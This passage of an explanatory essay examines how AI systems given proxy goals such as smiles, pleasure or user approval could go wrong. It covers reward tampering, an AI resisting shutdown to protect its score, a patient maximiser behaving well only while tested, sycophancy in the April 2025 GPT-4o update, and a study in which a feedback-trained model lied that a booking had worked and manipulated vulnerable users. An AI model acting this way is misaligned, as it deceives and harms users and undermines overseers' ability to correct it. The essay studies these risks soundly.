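4. Altering people raises its score more cheaply than improving their world.
5. So the AI will alter people, at the expense of whatever the goal leaves out.

### What happens to the things left out

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine a similar argument without endorsing it. Like Bostrom, they expect stated goals to be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define formally. Petersen notes that even "maximise paperclips" leaves much undefined. The programmers would have to decide whether to count a clip 20 nanometres long, or one that will never hold any paper because the AI has turned all the paper into clips.

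An incomplete goal isn't always harmful, however. Kovarik and colleagues credit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) with formalising why leaving some of our preferences out of an AI's goal can be catastrophic once the AI makes the best possible use of its resources. For example, suppose an AI divides 10 units of resources between pleasure *p* and autonomy *a*. The true value of the result is √(*p* × *a*), but the AI's goal counts only pleasure.

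| Pleasure | Autonomy | Score on the AI's goal | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Up to an even split, raising the score also makes people better off, so a developer who tested only this range would think the goal worked. After that, true value falls as the score rises. Moving from 5 units of pleasure to 8 lowers true value by 1 point, and moving from 9 to 10 lowers it by 3. The maximiser still takes the last unit because its score counts every unit equally.

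This result depends on pleasure and autonomy competing for the same resources, and on people needing both. If the true value were simply *p* + *a*, every split would be worth 10 and the omission would do no harm. The result also depends on autonomy having no minimum. If a rule reserved 3 units for it, the AI would choose 7 units of pleasure, and the true value would be about 4.6 out of a possible 5. But if the AI later had 100 units under the same rule, the true value would be about 17 out of a possible 50. A fixed safeguard can therefore preserve most of what people want while the AI has few resources, but a much smaller share as it gains more.

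The example cannot show how likely these outcomes are. Kovarik and colleagues argue that an informative model must not treat concepts such as "happy" as basic elements, and must let the AI dismantle almost anything in its environment and find ways around restrictions. The table meets none of these requirements. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model that met them might be too complex for anyone to solve, in which case scientists could not use current methods to settle whether the danger is real.

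### Maximisers with many options

The claim that the AI maximises its goal is doubtful, because neither the theorems about rational agents nor current training methods guarantee it. Kovarik and colleagues study a hypothesis about goals that an AI pursues "to the extreme", but the hypothesis doesn't include an estimate of how hard an AI would have to pursue a goal before serious harm began. An AI that pursued pleasure more moderately might stay near the middle of the table.

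Petersen suggests developers could also use several sources of reward, because a trick that earns one may not earn the others. An AI with rewards for both pleasure and autonomy, combined as in the formula for true value, would split its resources evenly. This approach protects only what developers thought to include, and Petersen concedes that several rewards are less likely to help if the AI can redesign itself.

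Almost by definition, a superintelligence could act in many ways. Kovarik and colleagues list four ways a powerful agent might get around restrictions. It could act through people and organisations, build tools or other agents to act for it, disable the restrictions, or do something its designers had not foreseen. Today's assistants have far fewer options, and they cannot, for example, perform surgery on their users.

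How easily an AI could alter people depends on how powerful it is. Luke Muehlhauser has suggested that a superintelligence might find it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting in jars than to maintain a utopia for them as they are. People would resist being altered, and a weak AI would get more smiles by being helpful, which is why Yudkowsky expects an AI that maximises smiles to behave well while it is weak.

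An AI that planned ahead would have another reason to behave well. Suppose it could bring 1,000 people an extra 20 smiles a day for ten years, which comes to 73 million smiles. A quintillion artificial smiles made later would be about 14 billion times as many. Even a tiny chance of making them would outweigh the smiles it could get by honest means, so the AI would do whatever kept that chance open. A well-designed AI and a patient smile maximiser would both behave well in testing, so good behaviour there is weak evidence against the argument, and the argument is harder to test.

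### Would a superintelligence know better?

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, thinks such scenarios are incoherent. The title refers to a remark by the writer Gary Marcus that a computer with the goal of maximising human pleasure might put everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore says we would question the sanity of a person who proposed to force this on a screaming population for its own good, and asks why we should call a machine superintelligent for doing the same.

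An intelligent AI would know that its concepts are imprecise, its probabilities may be wrong, and its designers make mistakes. When the programmers tell it that the dopamine drip is an error, it has strong evidence that something has gone wrong. Loosemore argues that it could continue only by treating its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. He expects such a system to notice the contradiction and make itself safer.

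The usual reply is that an AI can know what people meant without being motivated to do it. It can correctly believe both that the drip will maximise pleasure and that its programmers never wanted a drip. The protest shows that the programmers wrote the wrong goal, but an AI that maximises pleasure has no reason to correct that mistake. Similarly, a tax adviser who uses a loophole may know exactly what the legislators intended, and knowing more about the law helps him find more loopholes.

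This reply works only if the AI's goal is to maximise pleasure. If the goal is to do what the programmers meant, their protest is evidence that the drip would not achieve it. Loosemore is also right that developers can build in a check. Yudkowsky objects that an AI trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore answers, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, that an AI required to ask before acting would have to ask before rewiring anyone, and that its designers could give this rule priority over efficiency.

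That is a good answer, because a rule against acting without permission differs from a goal of getting as much approval as possible. But the programmers must still specify what counts as permission. If the AI describes the drip as a treatment to end depression, they may well say yes.

Loosemore would abandon designs built around a single utility calculation in favour of systems in which a great many weak constraints influence each decision, so that no single mistake can determine the outcome. He notes that people, of whom there are about seven billion, are already systems of this kind. They show that intelligence doesn't require a single goal, though few of them have had anything close to the power an AI has in the argument.

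Petersen is optimistic for a different reason. Programmers can't write out a complex goal in full, so a superintelligence would have to work out the details by looking for coherence among its possible goals and its beliefs about the world. Petersen thinks this reasoning could lead it to ethics. The philosopher Allan Gibbard has objected to a related view, arguing that someone like the emperor Caligula could want to maximise suffering and still be perfectly coherent. Petersen accepts that coherence alone may not be enough, but argues that any superintelligence would also hold certain beliefs that lead a coherent agent to behave ethically.

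### What language models change

Hibbard originally planned for simple machines to learn what happiness looks like, and for developers to then fix what they had learned as the goal of much more intelligent machines. Language models largely reverse this order. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that developers first train these models on a vast amount of human writing, which plausibly gives them human-like concepts of helpfulness and honesty early on. Most of the training that shapes how the models use these concepts comes afterwards.

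If someone asks a language model of 2025 or 2026 how to make a lonely man happier, it will normally suggest ways to meet people, not facial surgery. Developers can describe a goal in ordinary words, including the autonomy and friendships that a smile detector leaves out, and expect the model to understand roughly what they mean. This answers a good part of the argument in *Magical Categories* and makes it much less plausible that an AI would mistake smileys for happiness.

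However, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* notes that an AI may understand concepts such as happiness without being motivated by them. Training rewards whatever raters or automatic tests score highly, and a model that understands its developers' intentions well may also see where the scoring departs from them.

Developers could make the model's understanding the goal by having it score every plan on how well it matches what people mean by a good life. But if the model misjudges even one plan in a million, an AI that compares a billion plans will find about a thousand misjudged ones, and some of these may score higher than any good plan. These errors matter less if the AI considers only a few ordinary plans, or if people review its choice. Better understanding of human intentions therefore weakens the argument considerably as it applies to assistants that act within narrow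 limits, but less so for an AI that searches a huge range of actions for the highest score.

### Tampering with the score

An AI might also leave people alone and interfere with its own reward, which is another form of wireheading. Suppose its reward comes from a camera that counts smiles:

| What the AI does | Effect on people | Effect on its reward |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with their problems | They are happier | Rises |
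| Operates on their faces | They smile permanently | Rises |
| Shows the camera a recording of smiling people | None | Rises |

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* also treats changing people to get more reward as a form of wireheading, because the AI's reward depends on them. But the two problems need different remedies. Developers can base the goal on the AI's best estimate of what is happening in the world instead of on the camera's images. The AI then has no reason to use the recording, because it knows the recording makes nobody smile. It still has a reason to operate on people's faces, since this produces real smiles. Hibbard introduced the three-argument function to address that problem.

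Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, prove that under certain conditions tampering is always the best policy. Suppose the highest possible reward at each step is 1, tampering always earns it, and honest work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1. Rewards count for less the later they come, by a factor γ for each step. Tampering at every step is then worth 1/(1 − γ). One step of honest work, followed by the best possible future, is worth at most *r* + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least

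1/(1 − γ) − *r* − γ/(1 − γ) = 1 − *r*

If honest work earns a reward of at most 0.8 per step, the AI gets at least 0.2 less from each honest step than it would from tampering. The proof assumes that tampering is always possible and never fails, but developers can try to block it or make it unreliable.

Africa and Ting also tested this on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews, did simple arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. In one version of the experiment, each model graded its own work and received the grade as its reward. In another, each model still graded its own work, but the reward came from an external measure of quality.

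When Llama's grades for its own summaries determined its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the summaries' measured quality stayed near 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, quality was about 0.20. Self-grades for summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they did not, so much of the inflation was overconfidence unrelated to the reward. The effect was much weaker for film reviews, where the gap was about 0.20. Mistral inflated its grades for arithmetic but still got about 75% of it right.

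The external measure for summaries was ROUGE, which counts words shared with a reference summary and is only a rough guide to quality. Giving oneself full marks is also a very simple kind of tampering. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than these two. The experiment shows that training can teach a model to inflate its score when it controls the score, but it doesn't show that the model planned this.

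A powerful AI that only tampered with its own score, and left people's happiness alone, could still have a strong reason to stop them from reaching its off switch, because being switched off would end the high scores. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, tampering forever is worth 100, while tampering for ten steps before being switched off is worth about 9.6.

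## Wireheading and engineered contentment

An AI that maximised happiness might succeed by altering everyone's brains to make them feel wonderful. Many people's first reaction is that such a world would be horrible, though the people living in it would disagree, and it is hard to say what they would be missing. It is also unclear whether anyone knows how to produce the feeling. The famous experiments behind the idea of wireheading show less about happiness than people often assume.

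### Rats, patients and levers

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats will work for nothing more than a pulse of current in the brain. They found this partly by luck. Olds later recalled that one electrode had missed its target and landed in a different nerve pathway. In the experiment, each rat sat in a box with a lever that sent current to its electrode. The lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for thirty minutes, so the researchers could compare how much of the time the rat pressed it in each period, according to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*. Rats with an electrode in the septal area, near the middle of the brain, pressed often and for long periods while the current was on. At some other sites the current made no difference, and at others the rats did everything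 they could to avoid it.

Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reports that rats with electrodes in the best places pressed a lever up to 7,000 times an hour. One pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and resumed at the same rate. Well-fed rats reached the lever by crossing a grid that shocked their feet, and they put up with far more pain than rats that had gone a day without food would accept for a meal. But rats with electrodes in the septal area, the site made famous in 1954, seemed to get enough. One pressed 1,000 times when it had the lever for an hour a day, and only 1,000 times in 24 hours when the lever was always available.

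Olds used a maze to test whether the rats were merely caught in a compulsion. On the first day, their first run took over 100 seconds. On the fourth day, it took 12 seconds, although they had not yet received any current that day. The rats were clearly seeking the stimulation, but this doesn't show that they enjoyed it, and rats can't report what they feel.

The psychiatrist Robert Heath gave some of his patients buttons that let them electrically stimulate their own brains. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, which describes two of these patients, reports that patients will stimulate some regions very frequently for reasons other than pleasure. Heath's best-known subject, B-19, was a depressed man of 24 whom Heath was also trying to "cure" of homosexuality. According to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*, B-19 pressed his button some 1,500 times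 in three hours and protested vigorously when the session ended. Heath wrote that the man felt pleasure, alertness and warmth.

Gizmodo puts the number of presses at 850 and reports that the psychologist Kent Berridge, after reading the records, doubted that B-19 was having such a good time. Even at the lower figure, he pressed about every 13 seconds, which is odd if each press brought intense pleasure. He also had good reason to tell his doctor what the doctor hoped to hear. In a case published in 1986, a woman with a stimulator at home spent whole days using it, neglected her family, stopped washing and had an open sore on her finger from adjusting the device.

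### Wanting without liking

Someone still scrolling through her phone at two in the morning may have stopped enjoying it an hour ago. Berridge calls the pull towards a reward "wanting" and the pleasure of having it "liking", and argues that the brain produces them separately. In *Pleasure systems in the brain*, Berridge and Kringelbach (2015) attribute wanting to a large, widespread system and liking to a smaller set of "hedonic hotspots". They suspect that the electrodes used in the classic pleasure experiments may not have produced pleasure.

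*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* reports that L-DOPA, a medicine that raises dopamine levels in the brain, does not make ordinary people rate their pleasure higher. When people take amphetamine, the surge in dopamine is a good predictor of how much they say they want more of the drug, but a poor predictor of how much they say they like it.

Some stimulation does seem to feel good. The British Psychological Society describes a patient who reported bliss when researchers stimulated part of the insula, a region deep inside the brain. The researchers called it the first such account. Doctors are also exploring stimulation as a treatment for depression, but nobody has shown that it can keep healthy people blissful for decades. According to the Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* page, there is no reason why a method that produces real pleasure could not be found, and the hotspots are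 an obvious place to look. Future B, with its ten billion people under permanent stimulation, is therefore speculative, though nothing known about the brain rules it out.

The distinction matters for an AI that learns what makes people happy by watching what they pursue. Such an AI could put everyone in the condition of the woman with the home stimulator and count this as a success, because they would all pursue the current constantly. Their pursuit would not show that they were happy, so a hedonist would have as much reason to object as anyone else.

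### Four ways to make people content

Now assume that the AI has solved the technical problem and the contentment is real. It could come about in several ways:

| Method | What changes | Who decides | Can the person go back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen electrode | How she feels | She does | Yes, if she can still bring herself to switch it off |
| Imposed electrode | How she feels | The AI | Only if the AI lets her |
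| Lifelong mood-altering drugs | How she feels, perhaps from childhood | Her society, or she herself | Yes, though she may never have known anything else |
| Wants trained down | What she wants | Whoever trains her | She no longer has a reason to |

Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932) combines the last two. Its citizens take soma, a drug that lets them escape anything unpleasant without a hangover. The state also conditions them from before birth to like the work and rank they will have. Few citizens are miserable or would change anything. The state sends some of those who remain dissatisfied to islands where they can live among people like themselves, a much kinder treatment than Williamson's humanoids give.

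Training people to want less can raise an AI's score without making anyone feel better. Suppose Maya wants ten things and gets four, and training leaves her wanting only those four. If the AI scores the share of her wants that are satisfied, her score rises from 40% to 100%. If it subtracts frustrated wants from satisfied ones, her score rises from −2 to 4. If it only counts satisfied wants, her score stays at 4. Maya may be happier without six disappointments, or she may miss the pleasure of looking forward to things. Like Elster's fox, she has adaptive preferences, but someone else deliberately produced hers.

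Electrodes and drugs, by contrast, can make Maya feel better about getting four things out of ten while she still wants the other six. A hedonist therefore has a reason to favour them that does not automatically apply to the training. But a hedonist who is sure that the pleasure is real has no objection in principle to any of the four methods, whoever decides to use it. People who feel that an imposed electrode is much worse than a chosen one must care about something besides how the person ends up feeling.

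### Nozick's argument, premise by premise

Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user any experiences she likes while she floats in a tank, is the standard argument that people should care about something else. In its crudest form it says that if hedonism were true, nearly all reasonable people would connect to the machine, and that since they would not, hedonism is false. That is too quick, because people can be wrong about what is good for them. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out a more careful version that relies on finding the best explanation. With its last steps spelled out, it runs roughly as follows:

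1. Life in the machine would feel much better than life in reality.
2. Even when told to ignore their duties to others, most reasonable people prefer reality.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. The best explanation of that is that contact with reality really is good for a person.
5. So pleasure is not the only thing that is good for a person.

The thought experiment assumes that the machine works, so the worry that it might break down is irrelevant. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, also tries to rule out concerns about other people by letting everyone plug in, so that nobody needs the user to stay behind and look after them. Some philosophers reply that the machine would have to erase so much of the user's memory that she would not survive the process. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats this reply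 as another refusal to accept the thought experiment's assumptions. That seems fair, though Nozick invited the reply by calling plugging in "a kind of suicide".

For the third premise, Nozick suggests three things people might care about. They may want to do things, not just experience doing them. They may want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks there is no answer to whether someone who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. They may also want contact with something deeper than a world people have made. To address these concerns, he imagines a "transformation machine" that could first make you brave and kind, and a "result machine" that could bring about in the world whatever you would have achieved. He finds these machines disturbing too, because they live our lives for us.

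The fourth premise infers what is good for people from what they care about. This inference has a gap, since many people care about being rich, and it doesn't follow that those who don't are making a mistake. In his later version of the argument, from 1989, Nozick says contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important. He asks parents whether they would want their child to have a happy life in which her friends secretly sneer at her and her husband is unfaithful. Few parents would want this, even if she never found out.

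Wireheading need not involve deception, since someone whose brain is stimulated by an electrode may know exactly where she is and what is happening to her. She is more likely to miss out on doing things, because if she feels as good lying still as she would after finishing a novel, she has one less reason to write it.

### Asking people whether they would plug in

The second premise is a claim about what people prefer, so researchers have tested it. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's scenario to first-year students, and 84% chose reality. But about a third of those who chose reality gave reasons that ignored the scenario, such as a worry that the machine would malfunction.

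De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question by asking students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and to say whether they wanted to unplug. He told some that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Weijers later tried to eliminate the influence of people's preference for the familiar. He told students about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all the enjoyable parts in the machine. Boris must now spend the rest of his life in one or the other, and the students had to say which would be best for Boris himself.

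Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed this story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, asked people in the United States whether they should accept a permanent place in a machine that would give them "enhanced versions" of the people they loved. Some also read that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own.

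| Question | Who answered | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original scenario | 79 students | 16% |
| Already in the machine, prison outside | 24 students | 87% |
| Already in the machine, Monaco outside | 24 students | 50% |
| Boris, happier in the machine | About 80 students | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 online workers | 10% |
| Permanent place in a machine | 140 online workers | 42% |
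| The same, with family and friends in their own machines | 101 online workers | 68% |

De Brigard concludes that people reject Nozick's machine because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds aversion to risk. This must be partly right, because if people cared a great deal about reality, more than half of them would surely leave a simulation for a rich life in Monaco. But his version of the thought experiment makes the machine the familiar option, so status quo bias favors staying in it. People who leave could also lose every relationship they remember.

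Weijers's figures give a rough estimate of status quo bias. Between Nozick's scenario and the story about Boris, the share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. Of these, 16 came from removing distracting details, 12 from having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves, and 12 from splitting Boris's life evenly between the two worlds. The last two changes were meant to weaken status quo bias, so the bias may explain as many as 24 of the 40 points. Weijers tentatively puts it at about 25%, but wonders whether most or all of that is a wish to keep existing relationships.

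The share of respondents who would plug in rose by 26 points when they had no family or friends to stay for. The machine already offered improved copies of these people, so a pure hedonist would have had little reason to stay for the originals. Many respondents apparently wanted the actual people, which suggests that they valued more than the pleasure of their company.

Rowland's result may be weaker evidence that reality matters than it looks, because he gave people no way to answer that the two lives were equally good. He replies that only one of the 73 people who chose reality said in explanation that it made no difference. The result also faces what philosophers call the freebie problem. When the two lives are equally happy, people give up no happiness by choosing reality, so even someone almost certain that hedonism is true should choose reality in case hedonism is false.

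Rowland thinks many people hold a mixed view on which contact with reality is good for us but pleasure counts for more. On this view, whether to choose the machine depends on how much extra pleasure it offers. People in the free future A score 7 for happiness, and people in the stimulated future B score 10. Someone with the mixed view would choose B if they thought a life in contact with the world was worth 2 extra points, and A if they thought it was worth 4. A few small surveys of students and online workers can't establish how many points most people would give it.

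People's willingness to accept engineered contentment also depends on the method. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that 29% of people would accept an experience machine, but 53% would take an experience pill. The pill changes how people feel but leaves their view of the world intact, so they would give up having feelings that suit their situation, but not their contact with reality. About half of people seem willing to make that trade for pleasure. This makes a society on mood-altering drugs a more tempting prospect than a society in experience machines.

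*The experience machine and the expertise defense*, by Guido Löhr, reports evidence against the idea that philosophers are immune to these biases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality over the machine misread or resisted the thought experiment, compared with 39% of non-philosophers.

### Do people value more than happiness?

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that happiness is valuable but is not the only thing valuable for its own sake. A futurist had told him that pills would one day reproduce the joy of scientific discovery better than real discoveries could. Yudkowsky replied that he would not take them. He wants discoveries to happen, and he also cares whether people reach a good state of mind through their own efforts. The Alignment Forum page makes a similar point about a civilisation of wireheads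 tended by robots, which would have all the happiness it could hold but no art, love or science.

Hedonists explain such reactions in several ways. Matthew Silverstein traces our distrust of the machine to the desire for pleasure, which he thinks shapes all our other desires, including the desire for reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people who turn down the machine knowingly choose less pleasure, so Silverstein has to appeal to unconscious motives that nobody has demonstrated. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest instead that moral judgements influence our reactions. A life spent writing real books and helping real people does more for the world than a life in a tank that feels the same, so we call it better without asking whether it is better for the person living it.

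This last explanation is plausible, and no survey could rule it out completely. But it supports hedonism as a philosophical theory more than it supports an AI putting people in tanks. If someone wants to be useful to others, an AI that makes her useless and blissful overrides something she cares about, even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right that her life is no worse for her.

### Happier people with things to do

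The philosopher David Pearce has argued since *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995) that we should use biotechnology to end suffering, but he doesn't want a world of wireheads. Some people are cheerful nearly all their lives and still hold down jobs and notice when something is wrong. Pearce would use genetic engineering and other means to raise everyone's usual mood to that level and far beyond it, while preserving the ups and downs people use to judge how things are going.

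Suppose a woman's mood now moves between 2 and 8 on a ten-point scale, and a change raises that range to between 8 and 10. A quarrel with a friend would still lower her mood, to 8, and she would still have a reason to make up. If an electrode held her mood at 10, the quarrel would not affect how she felt.

Pearce's version addresses much of what troubles people about the tank, but a happiness maximiser wouldn't choose it. A mood that moves evenly between 8 and 10 averages 9, which is worse than a constant 10. The AI would keep the ups and downs only if it needed people to stay alert, and it wouldn't need that if robots could feed and protect them. Someone who prefers Pearce's world to the electrode is therefore requiring that people stay active and informed as well as happy.

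Lasting bliss also faces practical obstacles. *Wireheading Done Right*, an essay that defends the idea, points out that the same dose of most drugs has less effect each time, and that stopping brings on the opposite mood. The essay also warns that stimulants make people repeat whatever they are doing, sometimes for tens of hours. It suggests that electrodes avoid tolerance and withdrawal, but steadily pressing a lever for stimulation is better evidence of steady wanting than of steady pleasure.

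A subtler worry is that a person whose happiness is at 8 after her brother's funeral is not responding properly to his death. Nozick wrote in 1989 that we want a life and a self that happiness is "a fitting response to". Pearce could reply that grief is not valuable enough to justify imposing it on anyone who could do without it. People who have lost someone may well disagree, though many of them would not wish grief on their children.

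Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) starts where Pearce's project would end. It describes a world where machines do every job better than people and people can change their minds and bodies at will. This threatens leisure as well as work. There is little point in going to the gym if a pill would make you just as fit, or in practising the piano if you could acquire the skill without practice. The feeling of boredom would be easy to abolish, but a life spent counting blades of grass might still be boring even if the person living it were fascinated.

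Bostrom lists several things that would still be worth having. One is pleasure, which he thinks we shouldn't sneer at. Experience can also be rich, as when someone understands a great piece of music. Activities can be worth doing for their own sake, and people can take on purposes that require their own effort. A climber who wants to reach the summit on foot, for example, gains nothing from a helicopter. Ties to other people and to traditions could also supply such purposes, as when a friend wants a song that you wrote yourself.

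A goal of contentment alone does not determine most of what Bostrom discusses. Two populations could be equally happy while one lay still and the other climbed, composed music and argued. An AI whose only goal was happiness would choose whichever population took fewer resources to maintain.

### Consent and a way back

An electrode that someone chooses may feel exactly the same as one an AI imposes on her, but most theories of well-being give a reason to treat them differently. If well-being consists in getting what you want, stimulating someone who has refused it frustrates her wishes, at least until the AI changes them. If freedom or achievement is good in itself, the AI takes some of that away by imposing the electrode. Nozick thought that a person in the experience machine would not choose anything freely, and that our choosing is one of the things we want to be real.

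Hedonists have a different reason, which is that the AI may be wrong about what the person feels. Imagine that it is 90% sure that stimulation will raise someone from 7 to 10, with a 10% chance that it will produce craving without pleasure, which scores 0. Permanent stimulation is then worth 9 points on average. If the AI can undo a failure and return her to 7, the average is

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7 = 9.7

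A way to reverse wireheading is worth 0.7 points per person, or 7 billion points for a population of ten billion, and a happiness maximiser should want one for that reason alone. But its value falls as the AI becomes more confident, to only 0.007 points per person at 99.9% confidence. The AI would also want to control the switch itself, since it has no reason to give it to someone who might turn off a working electrode.

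Asking the person whether she wants to continue is not enough either, because craving would make her say yes. B-19 protested when his session ended, but he would have been just as likely to protest if he merely craved the next pulse as if he were in bliss. A better test is to switch the current off, wait for the craving to fade, and then ask. Users of Nozick's 1974 machine get a similar break when they come out every two years to choose their next experiences. De Brigard's results suggest that even then some people would go back in mainly because they had grown used to it. Someone considering an electrode could guard against this by agreeing beforehand to a trial month, then a month off before deciding.

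Most of the objections don't apply to an electrode chosen on those terms. Nozick accepted that a limited time in the experience machine might be harmless or even useful. A convinced hedonist could still say that an AI that really knew what people felt should go ahead without asking, because every refusal leaves someone less happy than she could be. This position is consistent, but it requires much better knowledge of pleasure than anyone has now. When an AI trains people to want less, even the month off doesn't help, because afterwards they still want what they were trained to want. Only consent they gave before the training began would count for much.

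## Evidence from AI systems trained to please people

Companies train chatbots partly on whether people like their answers, and social media platforms rank posts partly by whether people will react to them. No company has told an AI system to maximise human happiness, but approval and attention are proxies for what is good for users, much as smiles were in Hibbard's first proposal. A chatbot can win more approval or attention by flattering people, agreeing with them when they are wrong and giving them reasons to come back.

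### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), as well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to agree with or flatter users too much. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives a figure of 500 million people using ChatGPT each week at the time.

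OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which score answers for being correct, helpful, safe and liked, among other things. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

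A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 for quality and 5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval gets a weight of *w* and quality gets the rest, the honest answer scores 8 − 3*w* and the flattering one 5 + 4*w*. The honest answer is slightly ahead when *w* is 40% and slightly behind when it is 45%. Training would then push the model towards flattery, even though the developer still gives quality more weight than approval.

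OpenAI's checks before launch didn't catch the problem. Its automated test results were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, and the company decided to trust the users. The user trial relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward signal, so if people reward flattery, both the training and the trial will favour it.

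This is a real case in which training on a proxy for users' interests made a widely used system behave badly. It is weaker evidence about maximisers, because approval was only one signal among several, and people noticed the result and reversed it within days. The explanation also comes from OpenAI itself, which gives no figures for how much each change contributed.

### Do people prefer flattery?

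OpenAI's account implies that users tend to reward agreeable answers. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested this and also measured how common sycophancy is. They gave 11 leading models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful acts, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a document.

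Cheng and colleagues' main result is that AI affirms users' actions 49% more often than people do. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero and a relative increase from zero can't be calculated. The 47% counts only answers that took an explicit position. The typical model took one on 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of the whole set. Cheng and colleagues report that models still endorse actions far more than people do when they count the answers in other ways.

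The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Compared with people who talked to a non-sycophantic version, those who talked to a sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or do something else to repair the relationship. Yet they rated the quality of the answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using the chatbot again 13% higher.

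In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a single answer about it. Some were told that the answer came from an AI and others that it came from a person, though an AI had written all of them. People trusted the answers labelled as AI-written less, but were influenced by them just as much. Telling people that a flattering answer came from an AI therefore seems unlikely to protect them from its influence.

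The preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the instructions for the live chats. The sycophantic chatbot had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, while the other had to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, which made it a critic rather than a neutral adviser. Some of the gap may come from the critic making people more apologetic than they should have been, since nobody knew who had been in the wrong in the live chats. The experiments also measured what people intended to do after one exchange, not whether they later apologised.

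Even with these limits, the ratings give some support to OpenAI's explanation, since people gave higher marks to the chatbot that took their side. The preprint adds that its comparison of models used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, so sycophancy was common well before the April update. A user's rating also leaves out the other person in the quarrel. If Sam feels better because a chatbot has told him that he owes his sister nothing, he may give it a thumbs-up, but his sister can't rate the response.

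### Training on simulated users

The April update used approval as one signal among many. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when approval is the main goal. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated the answers. In each round, the researchers trained the model to imitate the highest-rated conversations and avoid responses like those in the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the process with the new model.

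The model had already gone through safety training and behaved well in most of the tests at the start. Within a few rounds, it had learned several harmful ways to get better ratings:

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to return to a harmful habit, such as taking drugs | Support for the habit | To encourage it |
| A booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Not hearing about an error | To claim the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
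| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The good time they had if they tried it | To leave out the risks |
| A user asks a political question that reveals their opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The third case is the closest to what people fear from a happiness maximiser. The model raised its score by getting simulated users to do something harmful, after which they rated it more highly. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this set-up is unrealistic, since the users always enjoyed themselves and never had time to regret what they did.

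Not everyone who talks to a chatbot about drugs wants encouragement, so the researchers also repeated the first case with only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful answers. The model learned to recognise these users from the descriptions of them in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

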